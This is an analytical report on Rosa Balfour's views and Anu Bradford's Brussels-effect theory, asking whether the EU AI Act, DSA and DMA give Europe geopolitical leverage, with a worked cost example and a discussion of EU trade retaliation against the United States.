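# Rosa Balfour on the EU AI Act and Digital Rulebook as a Source of Geopolitical Power

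## What is the EU's digital rulebook, and how could it give Europe power abroad?

Rosa Balfour directs Carnegie Europe, the Brussels centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. She specialises in European politics, institutions, and foreign and security policy, according to the Carnegie Endowment's profile *Rosa Balfour*. She has a doctorate in international relations from the London School of Economics and now studies how domestic politics affects Europe's role in the world. She comes to the EU's digital laws from foreign policy rather than technology law, and mostly asks whether they give Europe any influence with Washington and Beijing.

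The EU, a union of 27 countries with a shared market of about 450 million people, writes a great deal of law for technology that it mostly buys from others. In Carnegie Europe's *Can Europe Rival the United States and China?*, a debate that Balfour moderated in May 2026, the legal scholar Anu Bradford listed the platforms Europeans use every day, the cloud services their companies rely on and their payment systems, and concluded that "all those roads lead to America". Whether the EU can still gain influence abroad by writing rules for what others build depends on what those rules are and how a law made in Brussels could change what happens outside Europe.

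### The three main laws

"Digital rulebook" is a loose name for all of the EU's digital laws. The laws that matter most here are the AI Act, the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA).

The AI Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. The European Commission, the EU's executive, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. High-risk uses, such as software that sifts job applications, marks exams or scores borrowers, stay legal, but their providers will have to manage risks, check their data, keep logs and documentation, and make human oversight possible. Chatbot users must be told that they are dealing with a machine. The Act adds no new duties for spam filters or video games. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the large models that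 many other products run on. Their providers must be transparent and respect copyright. If a model could pose "systemic risks", its provider must also assess and reduce them.

Article 2 of the AI Act, reproduced by agora.eto.tech, covers any provider that places an AI system or model on the EU market, wherever it is based, as well as providers and users outside the EU if the system's output is used inside it. A firm in Texas that ranks applicants for an employer in Lyon therefore falls under the law even if all its staff and servers are in Texas. National authorities share enforcement with the AI Office, a body within the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models and can demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrections and impose fines. The highest fine, for banned practices, is €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according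 to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. The maximum for providers of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of turnover, again whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*.

Much of this does not yet bind anyone. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties arrive in stages, which the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* sets out:

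- 2 February 2025: the first eight bans.
- 2 August 2025: duties for general-purpose models.
- 2 August 2026: transparency rules, and the start of enforcement for the duties already in place.
- 2 December 2026: the ninth ban, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. Providers of certain generative systems already on sale before August also had until this date to make their output identifiable as AI-made.
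- 2 December 2027: duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and border control.
- 2 August 2028: duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as lifts and toys.

The EU postponed the last two dates in 2026 through the digital omnibus, a package to simplify its digital laws. So as of December 2026, the part of the Act with the most obligations will not apply for another year.

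The Digital Services Act of 2022 governs how online services handle illegal content and wider risks to society. It applies to hosting companies, marketplaces, social networks and other intermediaries that serve people in the EU, wherever the company is based. They must give users a way to report illegal content and explain to users why they removed a post. Platforms must also let users appeal. Other EU and national laws define which content is illegal. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population, must also assess the risks their services pose, for example to elections or to children, act to reduce those risks, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. The Commission enforces these extra duties, and national regulators enforce most of the rest. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

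The Digital Markets Act, adopted in 2022 like the DSA, deals with market power rather than content and safety. It applies only to "gatekeepers", companies that run a service, such as an app store, search engine or messaging app, that many businesses depend on to reach customers. In September 2023 the Commission named the first six, five of them American (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft) and one Chinese (ByteDance). A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above those of rivals or combine a person's data across its services without consent. It must let users remove preinstalled apps and install other app stores. The Commission alone enforces the Act. It can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for a repeated offence, and can even order one that systematically breaks the rules to sell parts of its business.

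All three laws base their maximum fines on worldwide turnover, so a company with small sales in Europe and large sales elsewhere risks a fine much larger than its European earnings. That gives it a reason to follow the rules in Europe, but not by itself a reason to follow them anywhere else.

### Bradford's theory of the Brussels effect

The best-known account of how EU rules spread beyond the EU comes from Bradford, a professor at Columbia Law School. Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2012) argued that the EU was exercising a large and underestimated power over global markets without needing treaties or other countries' cooperation. A shorter version, *Exporting Standards* (2014), explains the mechanism using the example of California, whose strict product rules often became the American norm because manufacturers wanted to sell there and preferred to make one version of a product. Bradford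 argues that the same logic holds in the world market only when five conditions are all met.

The leverage the EU gets from its market size varies by industry, because it depends on how large the EU market is relative to a company's other markets. Bradford's example is an EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars. It changed the behaviour of Japanese and Korean manufacturers, who sold many cars in Europe, but hardly affected American ones, who sold almost none there. The EU has more leverage in technology. In the 2026 debate, Bradford put Europe's share of revenue at 20 to 25% for many of the tech giants.

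A large market is of little use without regulatory capacity, meaning institutions with the expertise to write rules and the authority to punish violations. Bradford's third condition is a political preference for strict rules. A company that wants to follow one standard everywhere has to choose the strictest, because a product that meets it will normally meet the others too. According to Bradford, the United States had stricter consumer and environmental laws than Europe until the 1980s, when Europe overtook it.

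The target of the rule must also be unable to move away. Consumers are the clearest example. A tax on financial transactions in Europe might push trading to another financial centre, but a rule on what companies may sell to Europeans won't make those consumers leave. The digital laws mostly fit this pattern. An AI company can move its laboratory out of the EU, and many never had one there, but it must still follow the AI Act if it wants European customers.

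These four conditions get a foreign company to obey EU law in the EU. The rule spreads further only if the company also finds it costly or impossible to run different versions for different markets, which Bradford calls "non-divisibility". Sometimes the reason is legal. When the Commission blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, American approval became irrelevant, because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. Sometimes the reason is technical, as when Google found it hard to isolate the data it collected from Europeans. Often it is financial, as when Dow Chemical brought all its production into line with the EU's chemicals law, wherever it sold the goods. Bradford's counterexample is DVDs. Film distributors gave discs region codes, which let them vary release dates, content and prices by region at little cost. She writes that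 in a market like that, the EU can get companies to comply with its standard without the standard spreading worldwide.

Bradford (2021) says in *The European Union in a globalised world*, an interview about her later book on the subject, that this last condition explains the most in the theory. It is also the most important condition when applying the theory to AI.

### Two ways for a rule to spread

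Bradford uses the term *de facto* Brussels effect for cases where companies voluntarily apply an EU rule worldwide, changing how they do business even where local law stays the same. A *de jure* effect occurs when foreign governments write EU-style rules into their own law. In a 2014 article, Bradford treats the *de facto* effect as typical and notes that governments often don't go on to copy the rules. When they do, exporters can play a part. A company that has already paid to meet EU standards often has a motive to lobby its own government for the same rules, so that domestic competitors must bear the cost too. By 2021 Bradford had added other ways for EU rules to spread. EU laws are detailed and available in many languages, which makes them convenient templates for governments with few regulators of their own, and the EU offers technical help to those that want to copy them.

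The usual precedent for both effects is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since 2018. Bradford gives it as a case of technical non-divisibility, because the law requires companies to build privacy into a product's design, and a company that designs a product once tends to design it for the strictest regulator. Governments also copied the GDPR. Brazil's data protection law, passed in 2018, follows it closely. The Council of the EU, where the member governments sit, expresses the hope in *Artificial intelligence act* that the AI Act could set a global standard in the same way. Writing while the Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung, in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), distinguished changes in the AI products offered outside the EU from changes in the rules that other governments adopt. Either can happen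 without the other, so evidence on whether governments have copied the AI Act tells us little about what companies do.

This is partly power in the sense that a foreign minister would recognise. Bradford describes the effect as lying between cooperation and coercion, because nobody forces a foreign company to adjust, but one that refuses loses the European market. It also costs the EU, which has no army and a budget of around 1% of its members' GDP, very little, since the cost of a regulation falls mainly on the companies that comply with it. But Bradford's 2014 article treats the effect as largely a by-product of building the single market, and a by-product is hard to aim at a particular country. A government can raise a tariff on one country and drop it a few months later in return for a concession, but the EU cannot easily do that with a safety standard that also binds its own companies.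 Bradford also argued in 2014 that foreign governments could do little to resist the effect, but had become much less confident of this by 2026.

### A worked example

The fifth condition depends on a comparison of costs, and a small calculation with invented figures shows how easily the result can reverse.

Suppose a company sells software that screens job applicants, and a quarter of its customers are in the EU. To meet the EU's rules, it must spend €10 million on redesign, then €4 million a year on logging, documentation and human review for its EU customers. Doing the same for customers elsewhere would cost another €12 million a year. The company can sell one compliant product everywhere, or it can keep a cheaper version for the rest of the world. Keeping the cheaper version saves the €12 million a year, but the company then has to pay for two sets of code, two rounds of testing and two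 support teams.

| First-year cost | If splitting costs €20m | If splitting costs €3m |
|---|---|---|
| One compliant product worldwide | 10 + 4 + 12 = €26m | 10 + 4 + 12 = €26m |
| Separate EU and non-EU versions | 10 + 4 + 20 = €34m | 10 + 4 + 3 = €17m |
| Cheaper choice | One product | Separate versions |

An applicant in Brazil gets the protection of EU law in the left-hand column, without any action by Brazil, but gets none of it in the right-hand column. The law, the fine and the European market are the same in both columns, and only the cost of splitting differs. Extending the rules to everybody else costs €12 million, so the applicant is protected only if splitting costs more than that.

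The €14 million for Europe appears in every cell, so it does not affect the choice. A higher fine would make the company more careful in Europe but have no effect in Brazil. Stricter rules can even backfire. If they raised the cost of extending compliance from €12 million to €25 million, the company would split its product even at a splitting cost of €20 million. Reputation, however, can favour a single product. Bradford noted in 2021 that some companies do not want to tell customers elsewhere that Europeans get better treatment. If a single high standard brought this company an extra €10 million in profit, one product would again be cheaper, at a net €16 million against €17 million.

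The company could also leave the European market. If it earned €50 million a year there before these costs, it would stay in either case. If it earned €15 million, even the cheapest way of complying would cost more than that in the first year, and the company might withhold the product from Europe until selling there became worthwhile.

AI services generally seem closer to DVDs than to chemicals, because providers can treat European customers separately. The services run on the provider's servers, and the provider usually knows which country a customer is in. It can show a notice, keep a log or switch off emotion recognition for European accounts alone, at a cost much closer to €3 million than to €20 million. Rules on how a model is made are harder to confine to Europe. Few companies would want to train a second frontier model just for Europe, so a safeguard built in during training will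 probably reach users everywhere. The summary of training data that the AI Act requires is also public, so people outside Europe can read it. The rules on general-purpose models will therefore probably have more effect abroad than the rules on particular uses. Even so, a provider can release a model later in Europe or leave out the features that cause legal trouble.

The cost of separating European services from the rest can also change, and a strict law gives companies more reason to reduce it. Bradford pointed out in 2014 that companies that can't technically separate their services have an incentive to develop technology that makes it easier, and that search companies then unable to separate their European traffic might later learn how.

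## What has Balfour said about rules and market access as instruments of power?

Bradford's theory is mainly about whether companies find it cheaper to follow European rules everywhere. Balfour writes about Europe's standing with governments and has said very little about the digital laws themselves. Readers have to infer her view of the AI Act from texts on trade, security and the EU's legitimacy, plus one sentence and a few questions from a debate in May 2026.

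Those texts deal with three kinds of power, which Balfour doesn't always distinguish. Attraction works when other countries want what Europe has, including its laws. Market access works when a company or government accepts European conditions to sell in Europe. Retaliation is the threat to withdraw some of that access.

### Effects abroad

*Geopolitics and Economic Statecraft in the European Union* (Balfour, Baroncelli and colleagues, 2024), published in November 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump's re-election, examined how the EU was adapting to a world in which states use trade and technology against each other. "Economic statecraft" here means using economic tools for foreign policy goals. Balfour wrote the introduction with Sinan Ülgen, a Carnegie Europe fellow whose fields include digital policy. They argue that economic interdependence, once the source of Europe's influence, has become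 a weakness because other powers now use it as a weapon. They also doubt that "sovereignty" is the right word for Europe's aims in technology and defence, given how far the EU is from achieving it.

The introduction barely covers digital rules. Balfour and Ülgen leave AI regulation to a chapter by their colleague Raluca Csernatoni, so its arguments can't be attributed to Balfour.

Balfour's own chapter, on the EU's political legitimacy, comes closer to the subject. She reviews how scholars have explained the influence of a union that left most of its defence to its members and to NATO. Some called it a "civilian power", which relies on cooperation and non-military tools, and others a "normative power", a label Balfour finds rather idealistic. She then discusses the Brussels effect, a more recent explanation of how the EU projects power. She accepts the theory without asking whether it works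 as well for software as for chemicals.

Balfour worries that the EU is damaging its reputation. Brazil and Indonesia, among others, have accused it of using climate conditions as a cover for protectionism. She says that export controls, the European Chips Act, the Net-Zero Industry Act and the screening of foreign investment risk breaching or bending world trade rules. She does not include the AI Act, the DSA or the DMA in this list. A plausible reason, which Balfour doesn't give, is that the measures she lists restrict what crosses the EU's border or favour production inside it, whereas the AI Act applies equally to French and American providers.

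Balfour expects the damage to include weaker credibility, worse relations with partners and "contamination across policy fields". For example, a government angry about a carbon tariff might well become less willing to listen to Europe about AI. She ends the chapter by arguing that easing global tensions will take countries that want to cooperate and have something appealing to offer, and that the EU should remember where its strengths lie.

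In *Europe's Fledgling Economic Statecraft and the Trump Challenge*, published on 28 November, Balfour and Ülgen (2024) explained why Brussels misjudges its effect on others. Domestic needs drive European policies, and the member states settle the final form through hard bargaining. Countries such as Kenya and Indonesia have no representative in those negotiations, and the effects on outsiders "are not always properly assessed". Developing countries hear "green protectionism" when Europeans talk about stopping carbon-heavy production from moving abroad, and "digital divide" when Europeans talk about technological sovereignty.

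It is easy to read too much into that remark. Balfour wrote it with Ülgen, and digital policy is his field rather than hers. They give no example and cite no official who reacted this way. Technological sovereignty is also different from regulation. A government that fears a digital divide may worry that Europe will keep chips, computing power and investment for itself. A published safety law doesn't take those away, and it might even help by giving that government a template to copy. The AI Act could still widen the divide in another way, because a small company in Nairobi that sells high-risk software to Europeans must meet much the same duties as Microsoft, with far fewer lawyers. Balfour and Ülgen don't make this further argument themselves.

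In April 2025, a hundred days into Trump's second term, Balfour (2025) put the warning more bluntly in *Europe Tried to Trump-Proof Itself. Now It's Crafting a Plan B*. She wrote that the EU's turn towards security "will come at the expense of its soft power" and damage its reputation at home and abroad. Soft power is the ability to get what you want because others admire you or want to be like you. She makes this prediction in one sentence, without measuring soft power, and it concerns rearmament rather than digital law. The same article also describes trade ties that could offset the loss. Trump's tariffs had prompted a flurry of promises to pursue new trade deals, with the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and the Philippines among the possible partners. Balfour thought the EU could become a node in a trade and cooperation network that offered an alternative to American protectionism.

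### Greenland and the threat to retaliate

In January 2026, Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his wish for the United States to take over Greenland, a Danish territory. Six of them were EU members that had sent troops to the island in solidarity with Denmark. According to *The end of the Turnberry truce* (2026), from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, the increase was to be 10% from 1 February and 25% from 1 June.

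Trump then dropped the tariff threat. In *The EU Finally Used an Economic Threat Against Trump*, published in the Guardian on 24 January, Balfour infers from the episode that Europe has economic leverage and can use it. But according to the second half of the headline, the markets forced the climbdown, and Balfour doubts that the EU had the votes to activate its strongest tool, the anti-coercion instrument.

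Balfour puts the possible retaliation at $93 billion, but she probably meant euros. Bruegel describes EU tariffs on €95 billion of imports from the United States, and Balfour's colleague Stefan Lehne speaks of a "90 billion package", whereas $93 billion would be only about €80 billion. The figure is the value of the goods covered, not the cost to Americans. The EU had planned surcharges of 10% to 30%, which would have come to between €9.5 billion and €28.5 billion if trade had stayed the same.

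The EU had adopted this package in July 2025, then suspended it after the Turnberry agreement, a tariff deal with Washington that Balfour considers badly tilted towards the United States. The suspension was due to expire on 7 February 2026, six days after Trump's first tariffs, so retaliation would have begun more or less by default unless the European Commission proposed to extend the suspension.

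The anti-coercion instrument would have taken much longer. The EU adopted it in 2023, after China had put pressure on Lithuania, and on European companies that used Lithuanian parts, over a Taiwanese office in Vilnius. The German Marshall Fund's *The EU’s Anti Coercion Instrument* describes how it works:

1. The Commission has up to four months to examine whether a foreign government is using trade or investment to force a political choice on the EU or a member state.
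2. If the Commission finds coercion, the member governments have eight to ten weeks to vote on that finding. It takes 55% of them, representing 65% of the EU's population, to approve it.
3. The Commission must then try to settle the matter by talking to the other country.
4. If that fails, it can impose countermeasures. They must be proportionate and reversible, and the Commission has to end them once the coercion stops.

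Besides tariffs, the available measures include limits on services and investment, exclusion from public contracts and the suspension of intellectual property rights. Limits on services matter in a dispute with the United States, which sells Europe more services than it buys. But at the normal pace, a case opened on 20 January would have passed the first two stages only in July, after both of Trump's tariff dates. The EU can move faster, but only if enough governments want to. A decision needs the support of 55 per cent of the 27 members, or at least 15 governments, and a few large countries can block it because of the population threshold. Balfour's doubt about the votes is therefore reasonable. According to Lehne, the tariff package itself lacked support in 2025 because countries were protecting different industries and many feared that Trump would abandon Ukraine.

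Balfour gave a fuller account of whether European leverage worked in May 2026, as a guest on *Will Europe Ever Stand Up to Trump?*, an episode of Carnegie Europe's podcast Europe Inside Out. The Europeans "mooted the idea" of the instrument, she said, but didn't go through with it, because the markets picked up on it and Trump backed down. On this account, the threat put pressure on Trump through investors' reaction to it. That is possible, but investors may instead have been reacting to Trump's own tariffs, or to the prospect of one NATO member seizing land from another, and would have done so even if Brussels had stayed silent. Balfour's account doesn't rule this out. One way to check would be to see whether prices moved when Trump made his announcement or when European leaders began to talk about retaliation.

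Doubt about the votes weakens her inference but does not refute it. An investor who shared that doubt would have given the anti-coercion instrument little weight, but could still have taken the tariff package seriously because it was already adopted and close to returning. If Europe's threats influenced anyone, the ordinary tariffs were more likely the reason.

The Commission advises in its guidance that the instrument works best if the EU never has to use it, the German Marshall Fund reports. This also creates a problem for the instrument's defenders, because if the EU never uses it, observers can't tell whether it has deterred opponents or the EU is too divided to use it. In this case it clearly failed to deter the original threat, which Trump made more than two years after the law was adopted.

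A Guardian essay of 8 February 2026 took nearly the opposite view from Balfour's, arguing that Trump had repeatedly been right to believe Europeans would rush to make a deal. It pointed to the lopsided trade agreements that the EU and the UK had accepted. This is hard to dispute given the record of 2025. Balfour herself said in May that placating Trump had secured Europe a few months of American support for Ukraine and shouldn't continue. She also called the use of Europe's trade tools "untested territory", which is more cautious than the January headline. Greenland is the best evidence for her view that Europe has leverage, but it is a single case, and its outcome has at least two plausible causes.

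Wanting Europe to use its economic weight conflicts less than it may seem with warning that it is losing its soft power, because economic measures differ in which countries they hurt. A carbon tariff can hurt exporters in countries that have done nothing to Europe. Countermeasures under the anti-coercion instrument target the country that started the dispute and end when the coercion stops. Brazil, for example, has little reason to resent a European tariff on American goods and might even gain some sales from it.

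### The debate of May 2026

Balfour's only direct remarks on digital regulation come from the debate she moderated on 19 May 2026 with Bradford and Noah Barkin, of the research firm Rhodium Group, who follows China's relations with Europe. The debate, *Is Europe in Danger of Becoming a U.S. or China Colony?* (Balfour, Bradford and Barkin, 2026), was about Europe's dependence on the United States and China. The recording came out on 3 June as a podcast, *Europe Head-to-Head* (Balfour, Barkin and Bradford, 2026).

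Balfour mostly asked questions, and moderators often raise views they don't hold. For example, she asked Bradford whether regulation was losing its edge and whether this was a moment to pause it, but we can't infer her own views from either question.

In one of her questions, Balfour claimed that the Trump administration had caught Europeans off guard by treating defence, trade and tech regulation as a single issue, when they were used to handling each separately. If she is right, a digital law can now hurt Europe in a negotiation about tariffs or troops, even if it works well as a law. Balfour asked what the EU should do about this. Bradford suggested a body modelled on the American National Security Council, in which the people responsible for trade, defence and technology would decide together, an idea she credited to the writer Luuk van Middelaar. Balfour had already identified the underlying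 weakness in a 2024 chapter. Brussels runs trade policy for the whole EU, while foreign policy stays largely with national governments, so any attempt to use trade policy for foreign policy goals is uncertain from the start.

Balfour also said that Europe should stop listing its weaknesses. She wanted to "flip all this" and asked how Europe could better use its economic power, its regulatory power and a market she called indispensable to both the United States and China. Americans and Europeans often try to imagine Europe without American technology, and she asked how the United States would manage without the European market.

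The guests provided the numbers that support her. Bradford pointed to the large share of revenue that American tech companies earn in Europe. Barkin said that China makes about a third of the world's manufactured goods, which he expects to approach half by the end of the decade, but accounts for only about 13% of global demand. It has to sell the rest somewhere, and the American market is closing. Barkin added that Europe is "not great at using our leverage", partly because 27 countries have to agree. These figures show that losing access to Europe would hurt American companies and China, but not that Europe could withstand the effects of shutting anyone out. "Indispensable" is also a strong word for a market that provides a fifth or a quarter of a company's revenue.

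Balfour has expressed cautious optimism about European unity, in a passage that Carnegie Europe's transcript attributes to Barkin. The speaker discusses a 2019 Commission document that described China as at once a partner, a rival and a competitor, and reports a "perception in Brussels" that European governments have moved closer together over the past five or six years, at least in how they analyse the problem. The passage is clearly the rest of Balfour's question, because it ends with "What do you think?" and Barkin, who lives in Berlin, then answers.

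Balfour made her clearest statement on digital rules after Bradford had defended them at length. Picking up Bradford's points before turning to Barkin, she said that a "human centric technological environment that is regulated", with human rights at its centre, "is attractive well beyond Europe". She prefaced this with "I think", so it counts as her own opinion even though the idea began with Bradford. She gave it only one sentence and named no law, nor any country that finds such an environment attractive, before the discussion moved on to China and raw materials.

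It isn't clear who is supposed to be attracted. If she meant governments, the claim supports Bradford's *de jure* effect, the copying of EU laws. If she meant the public, the claim could be true but change nothing for years, because people who would like European protections may live under governments that don't want to provide them. Companies hardly need to be attracted, since a firm may intensely dislike a European rule and still apply it worldwide because splitting its product costs too much.

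Balfour was more definite about what kind of power Europe should be, saying that she would "continue to argue" for being a cooperative international actor. She asked how Europe could make itself an indispensable partner without behaving like China or the United States. Europe had invested heavily in its reputation for cooperation, and she thought it should continue to do so. Bradford also wanted partnerships with other democracies but put more weight on force. She called for Europe to "embrace the language of power" and to be ready to shut some American companies out of its market or stop honouring some of their intellectual property rights. Balfour didn't endorse these proposals.

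On the podcast with Lehne, also in May, Balfour gave one example of what a cooperative Europe could do about AI. She wants Europeans to help shape talks among the big powers on the dangers AI could pose to humanity, like the arms control talks of the 1970s and 1980s, even though Europe is not a major power in the field. She didn't mention that Europe already has an AI law with rules on systemic risk. She bases her case on Europe's interest in the outcome rather than on any authority it has earned by regulating.

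The rest of her recent work adds little. *The European Radical Right in the Age of Trump 2.0* (Balfour, Lehne and Ventura, 2025) covers trade, migration, climate policy and American support for nationalist parties in Europe. Its discussion of Vice President JD Vance's February 2025 trip to Munich, where he attacked Europe's "threat from within", does not mention the AI Act, the DSA or the DMA.

### What the digital laws contribute

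Attraction depends more on the digital laws than the other two kinds of power do. If people abroad admire Europe's way of governing technology, they admire particular rules, and the attraction would fade if Europe dropped or stopped enforcing them. Attraction also depends on things unrelated to technology, such as whether the EU follows the trade rules it recommends to others, which is why Balfour's 2024 warnings about carbon tariffs and subsidies are relevant here.

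Europe's leverage from market access comes from its hundreds of millions of customers, whom it had long before it had a law on AI and would keep if it repealed the AI Act. The law determines what Europe uses that leverage to demand. Without it, an American company would still want to sell in Europe, but nothing would require it to document its hiring software or assess the risks of its models. So when Balfour lists economic and regulatory power side by side, she is describing a source of strength and a way of using it.

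The EU barely needs its digital laws to retaliate. The tariffs it prepared in 2025 covered goods, and its anti-coercion instrument is based on its trade powers. The closest connection to the digital laws is that the instrument, according to the German Marshall Fund, permits measures such as extra regulatory requirements and stricter conformity checks for the coercing country's firms. In principle, the EU could make American AI products pass tougher tests than anyone else's until the US backed down.

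That would let the EU aim its digital rules at a single country, which the Brussels effect cannot do. It would also damage the attraction that Balfour values. The EU's best answer to the charge of protectionism is that its digital laws treat everyone alike, and it would struggle to maintain that if it tightened its AI checks to gain leverage in a dispute over Greenland.

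## Can rules make up for weak technology and industry?

Balfour has never claimed that rules can make up for weak technology and industry. When she writes about Europe's economy, she treats industrial and technological capacity as something Europe has to build, and she mostly blames national governments for not building it.

### Balfour on competitiveness

Most of this debate starts from the 2024 report that Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, wrote for the European Commission. Draghi concluded that Europe had largely missed the internet revolution and that the tech sector explained most of its productivity gap with the United States. Only four of the world's 50 biggest tech companies were European. Draghi also called for a lot of government action, though people often cite his report as a plea for less regulation. In Carnegie Europe's *Europe's New Economic Statecraft*,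 a late 2024 podcast with Balfour, the Carnegie scholar Erik Jones picked out three of Draghi's ideas that he thought no serious economist would have advocated 20 years earlier. Draghi wanted to use subsidies and other incentives to steer private capital, have the EU provide some of them because not every country can afford its own, and combine them with trade policy.

Balfour accepts most of this. In November 2024, she and Ülgen wrote that the EU needed an industrial policy that could compete with American and Chinese state intervention while keeping competition fair at home. Europe would have to decide which industries to favour, which companies to promote as champions and how to share the gains. Some people would lose, and a decade of austerity had weakened the welfare systems meant to help them. Without enough investment, they warned, the needs of defence, climate and digitalisation could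 conflict. They didn't say which industries they would pick, or whether AI should be one of them.

In April 2025 Balfour argued that voters would more readily support higher defence spending if it formed part of a broader strategy of economic and technological innovation. She said the money might also revive a stagnant economy, but that spending alone would not make Europe better able to defend itself while its defence industry and procurement remained fragmented.

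Balfour isn't asking for self-sufficiency. On the 2024 podcast she said that technological sovereignty seemed to her "a contradiction in terms", because technology has no borders. But while ideas cross borders easily, a data centre stands in one country and its owner answers to one government. Technological sovereignty is not a contradiction if it means being able to build or securely obtain what a society depends on, and Balfour's worries about dependence suggest that she wants something like this.

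By 2026 she was losing patience. In January she criticised leaders for the "underwhelming implementation" of Draghi's report and of Enrico Letta's report on the single market. On Europe Inside Out in May, she said that the EU was much more powerful in trade than in technology, where Europeans lacked competitiveness and innovation. She put the delay down mostly to "blockages in the member states" rather than to the United States. (The remark on the same podcast that Europe is an "American colony" in technology was Stefan Lehne's.)

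Estimates of how slowly governments have acted on Draghi's recommendations vary. CaixaBank Research's *How far has the EU progressed on the Competitiveness Compass?* found that by January 2026 the EU had fully implemented 15% of them and partly implemented another 24%. The French think tank Institut Montaigne tracked more than 560 recommendations and put the rate at 30% almost two years after the report, which it considered surprisingly high. In September the technology initiative JEDI found that the EU had not fully carried out any key recommendation, and gave defence, space and AI a score of 25%, according to Euronews' *EU falls short on Draghi reform agenda, new report shows* (2026). Institut Montaigne's list probably includes many small items that Brussels can deal with on its own, which would help explain its higher rate.

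JEDI's director also said that a third of the agenda would require no money, only "political courage", which fits Balfour's complaint. Her complaint also fits what Jan Techau of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, told her in *Can Europe Ever Trust the United States Again?*, a Carnegie Europe debate she moderated in January 2026. He said the Commission can adopt a competitiveness agenda, but national governments have to reform labour markets, pensions and research, and the fights over those reforms can bring a government down.

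None of these texts by Balfour offers regulation as a substitute for industry. Her co-author Ülgen (2025) comes closer in *Devising economic statecraft*, where he called the EU a "regulatory superpower" even though it may not have the most dynamic economy among democracies. But he added that this status depended heavily on a world that valued rules.

### The question about a pause

In the Carnegie Europe debate of May 2026, Balfour asked Bradford how she would reframe her book on the Brussels effect today. Balfour said that Europeans had until recently been talking about how well the GDPR worked, but now even Draghi wanted to pause AI regulation. She asked whether this was a time to pause, to double down, or to leap ahead and think about the rules that the future would require. Balfour didn't pick an answer. She commented afterwards that regulated, human-centred technology is attractive abroad,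 which suggests some sympathy for keeping the rules, but someone who believes that could still want to delay some of them.

In September 2025, Draghi called the AI Act another source of uncertainty, according to SGH Warsaw School of Economics' *Draghi softens criticism of the European Commission* (2025). He wanted to pause only the next stage, the duties for high-risk systems, until their drawbacks were clearer. There is a good case for this, because a company developing medical AI in 2025 had to plan for duties without technical standards showing how to meet them. It could wait, or it could guess and risk having to redesign the product later. A large American company can afford a wrong guess more easily than a European start-up can.

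Bradford replied that the choice between regulating technology and developing it was a "false dichotomy". She was open to simplifying the rules and said that Europe needed prosperity to be secure and a competitive tech sector to be prosperous. But she did not think deregulation would create such a sector. She predicted that even if the EU dismantled the AI Act today, large numbers of AI companies would not emerge from Europe within five years.

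Bradford blamed four other things. Europe still has no real single market for digital services, so a growing company meets different rules in 27 countries. She said that one AI Act is better than 27 separate ones. Europe's capital markets are too fragmented to fund companies as they grow. Its bankruptcy laws punish failure, which discourages founders from taking risks and denies them a second chance. And talented people from around the world have preferred to work in the United States. Bradford saw an opportunity for Europe to invite them instead, because the Trump administration was making America less welcoming to immigrants.

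Nobody can test her prediction without repealing the Act, but the timing partly supports it. *Breaking Barriers, Boosting Growth*, by Guinea, Sharma and colleagues, reports that the average EU worker produced 95% as much per hour as an American in the late 1990s and has fallen further behind since. The GDPR began to apply in 2018 and the AI Act entered into force in 2024, so these rules can't have started the decline, although they could be prolonging it.

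Bradford also argued that regulation helps innovation by giving people reason to trust AI, and pointed to the American backlash against the technology. She offered no evidence that trust leads companies to adopt more AI. Europe's experience can't yet show whether she is right, because most of the Act's duties have not taken effect.

She said Europeans pay too much attention to building large models, which takes enormous amounts of capital and energy. She advised them to learn from China and concentrate on applying AI, especially in industries where Europe is already strong and in machines that act in the physical world. Success there would give Europe leverage by making it an indispensable supplier.

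This is in slight tension with her defence of the AI Act. The Act's heaviest duties fall on particular uses of AI, including safety functions in machinery and other regulated products, which are the kind of application she wants Europeans to sell. The high-risk rules may burden a European maker of factory robots more than an American company that sells a general-purpose model. Her strategy can still work if the rules make buyers trust European machines, or if compliance costs little compared with developing them. But the cost of the rules matters more to Europe under her strategy than it would if Europeans only bought AI from others.

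### The case that digital rules slow Europe down

ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours open trade, has made the fullest case against the digital rulebook. Guinea and Sharma, in *The Future of European Digital Competitiveness*, count nearly 100 EU laws on technology and argue that limits on the data companies can collect and combine are a bigger problem than compliance costs. A large company can work with the data it already holds, but a small one has to buy data services, which the rules make more expensive. As a result, fewer digital companies grow, and businesses in other sectors adopt new tools more slowly.

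Guinea and Sharma's best evidence concerns the GDPR. Two years after it took effect, European companies stored on average 26% less data than American ones and had cut their computing by 15% relative to them. Another study they cite found that the number of new apps fell by half. Comparisons before and after a law, and with companies outside its reach, are reasonably good evidence that the law caused the change. But the GDPR was partly meant to make companies hold less personal data, and none of these three figures measures productivity. Guinea and Sharma also acknowledge that the DSA, the DMA and the AI Act are too recent for empirical evidence.

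Guinea and colleagues tried to measure the economic effect more directly. They scored EU countries and sectors on how widely companies used six digital technologies, such as cloud computing, between 2014 and 2021. They multiplied this score by an OECD index of restrictions on trade in services, and tested how a sector's value added changed with the combined score. A 10% increase in the combined score was associated with 1.3% less value added.

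The 1.3% figure means that digital technology seems to do less for a sector's output where trade in services is more restricted. It doesn't mean that a 10% cut in red tape would raise output by 1.3%, because the combined score rises by 10% either when restrictions rise by 10% or when restrictions stay the same and companies use 10% more technology. The restrictions also include limits on setting up a business or sending staff abroad, which are not digital laws. The same test with an index of restrictions on digital services did not produce a statistically significant result.

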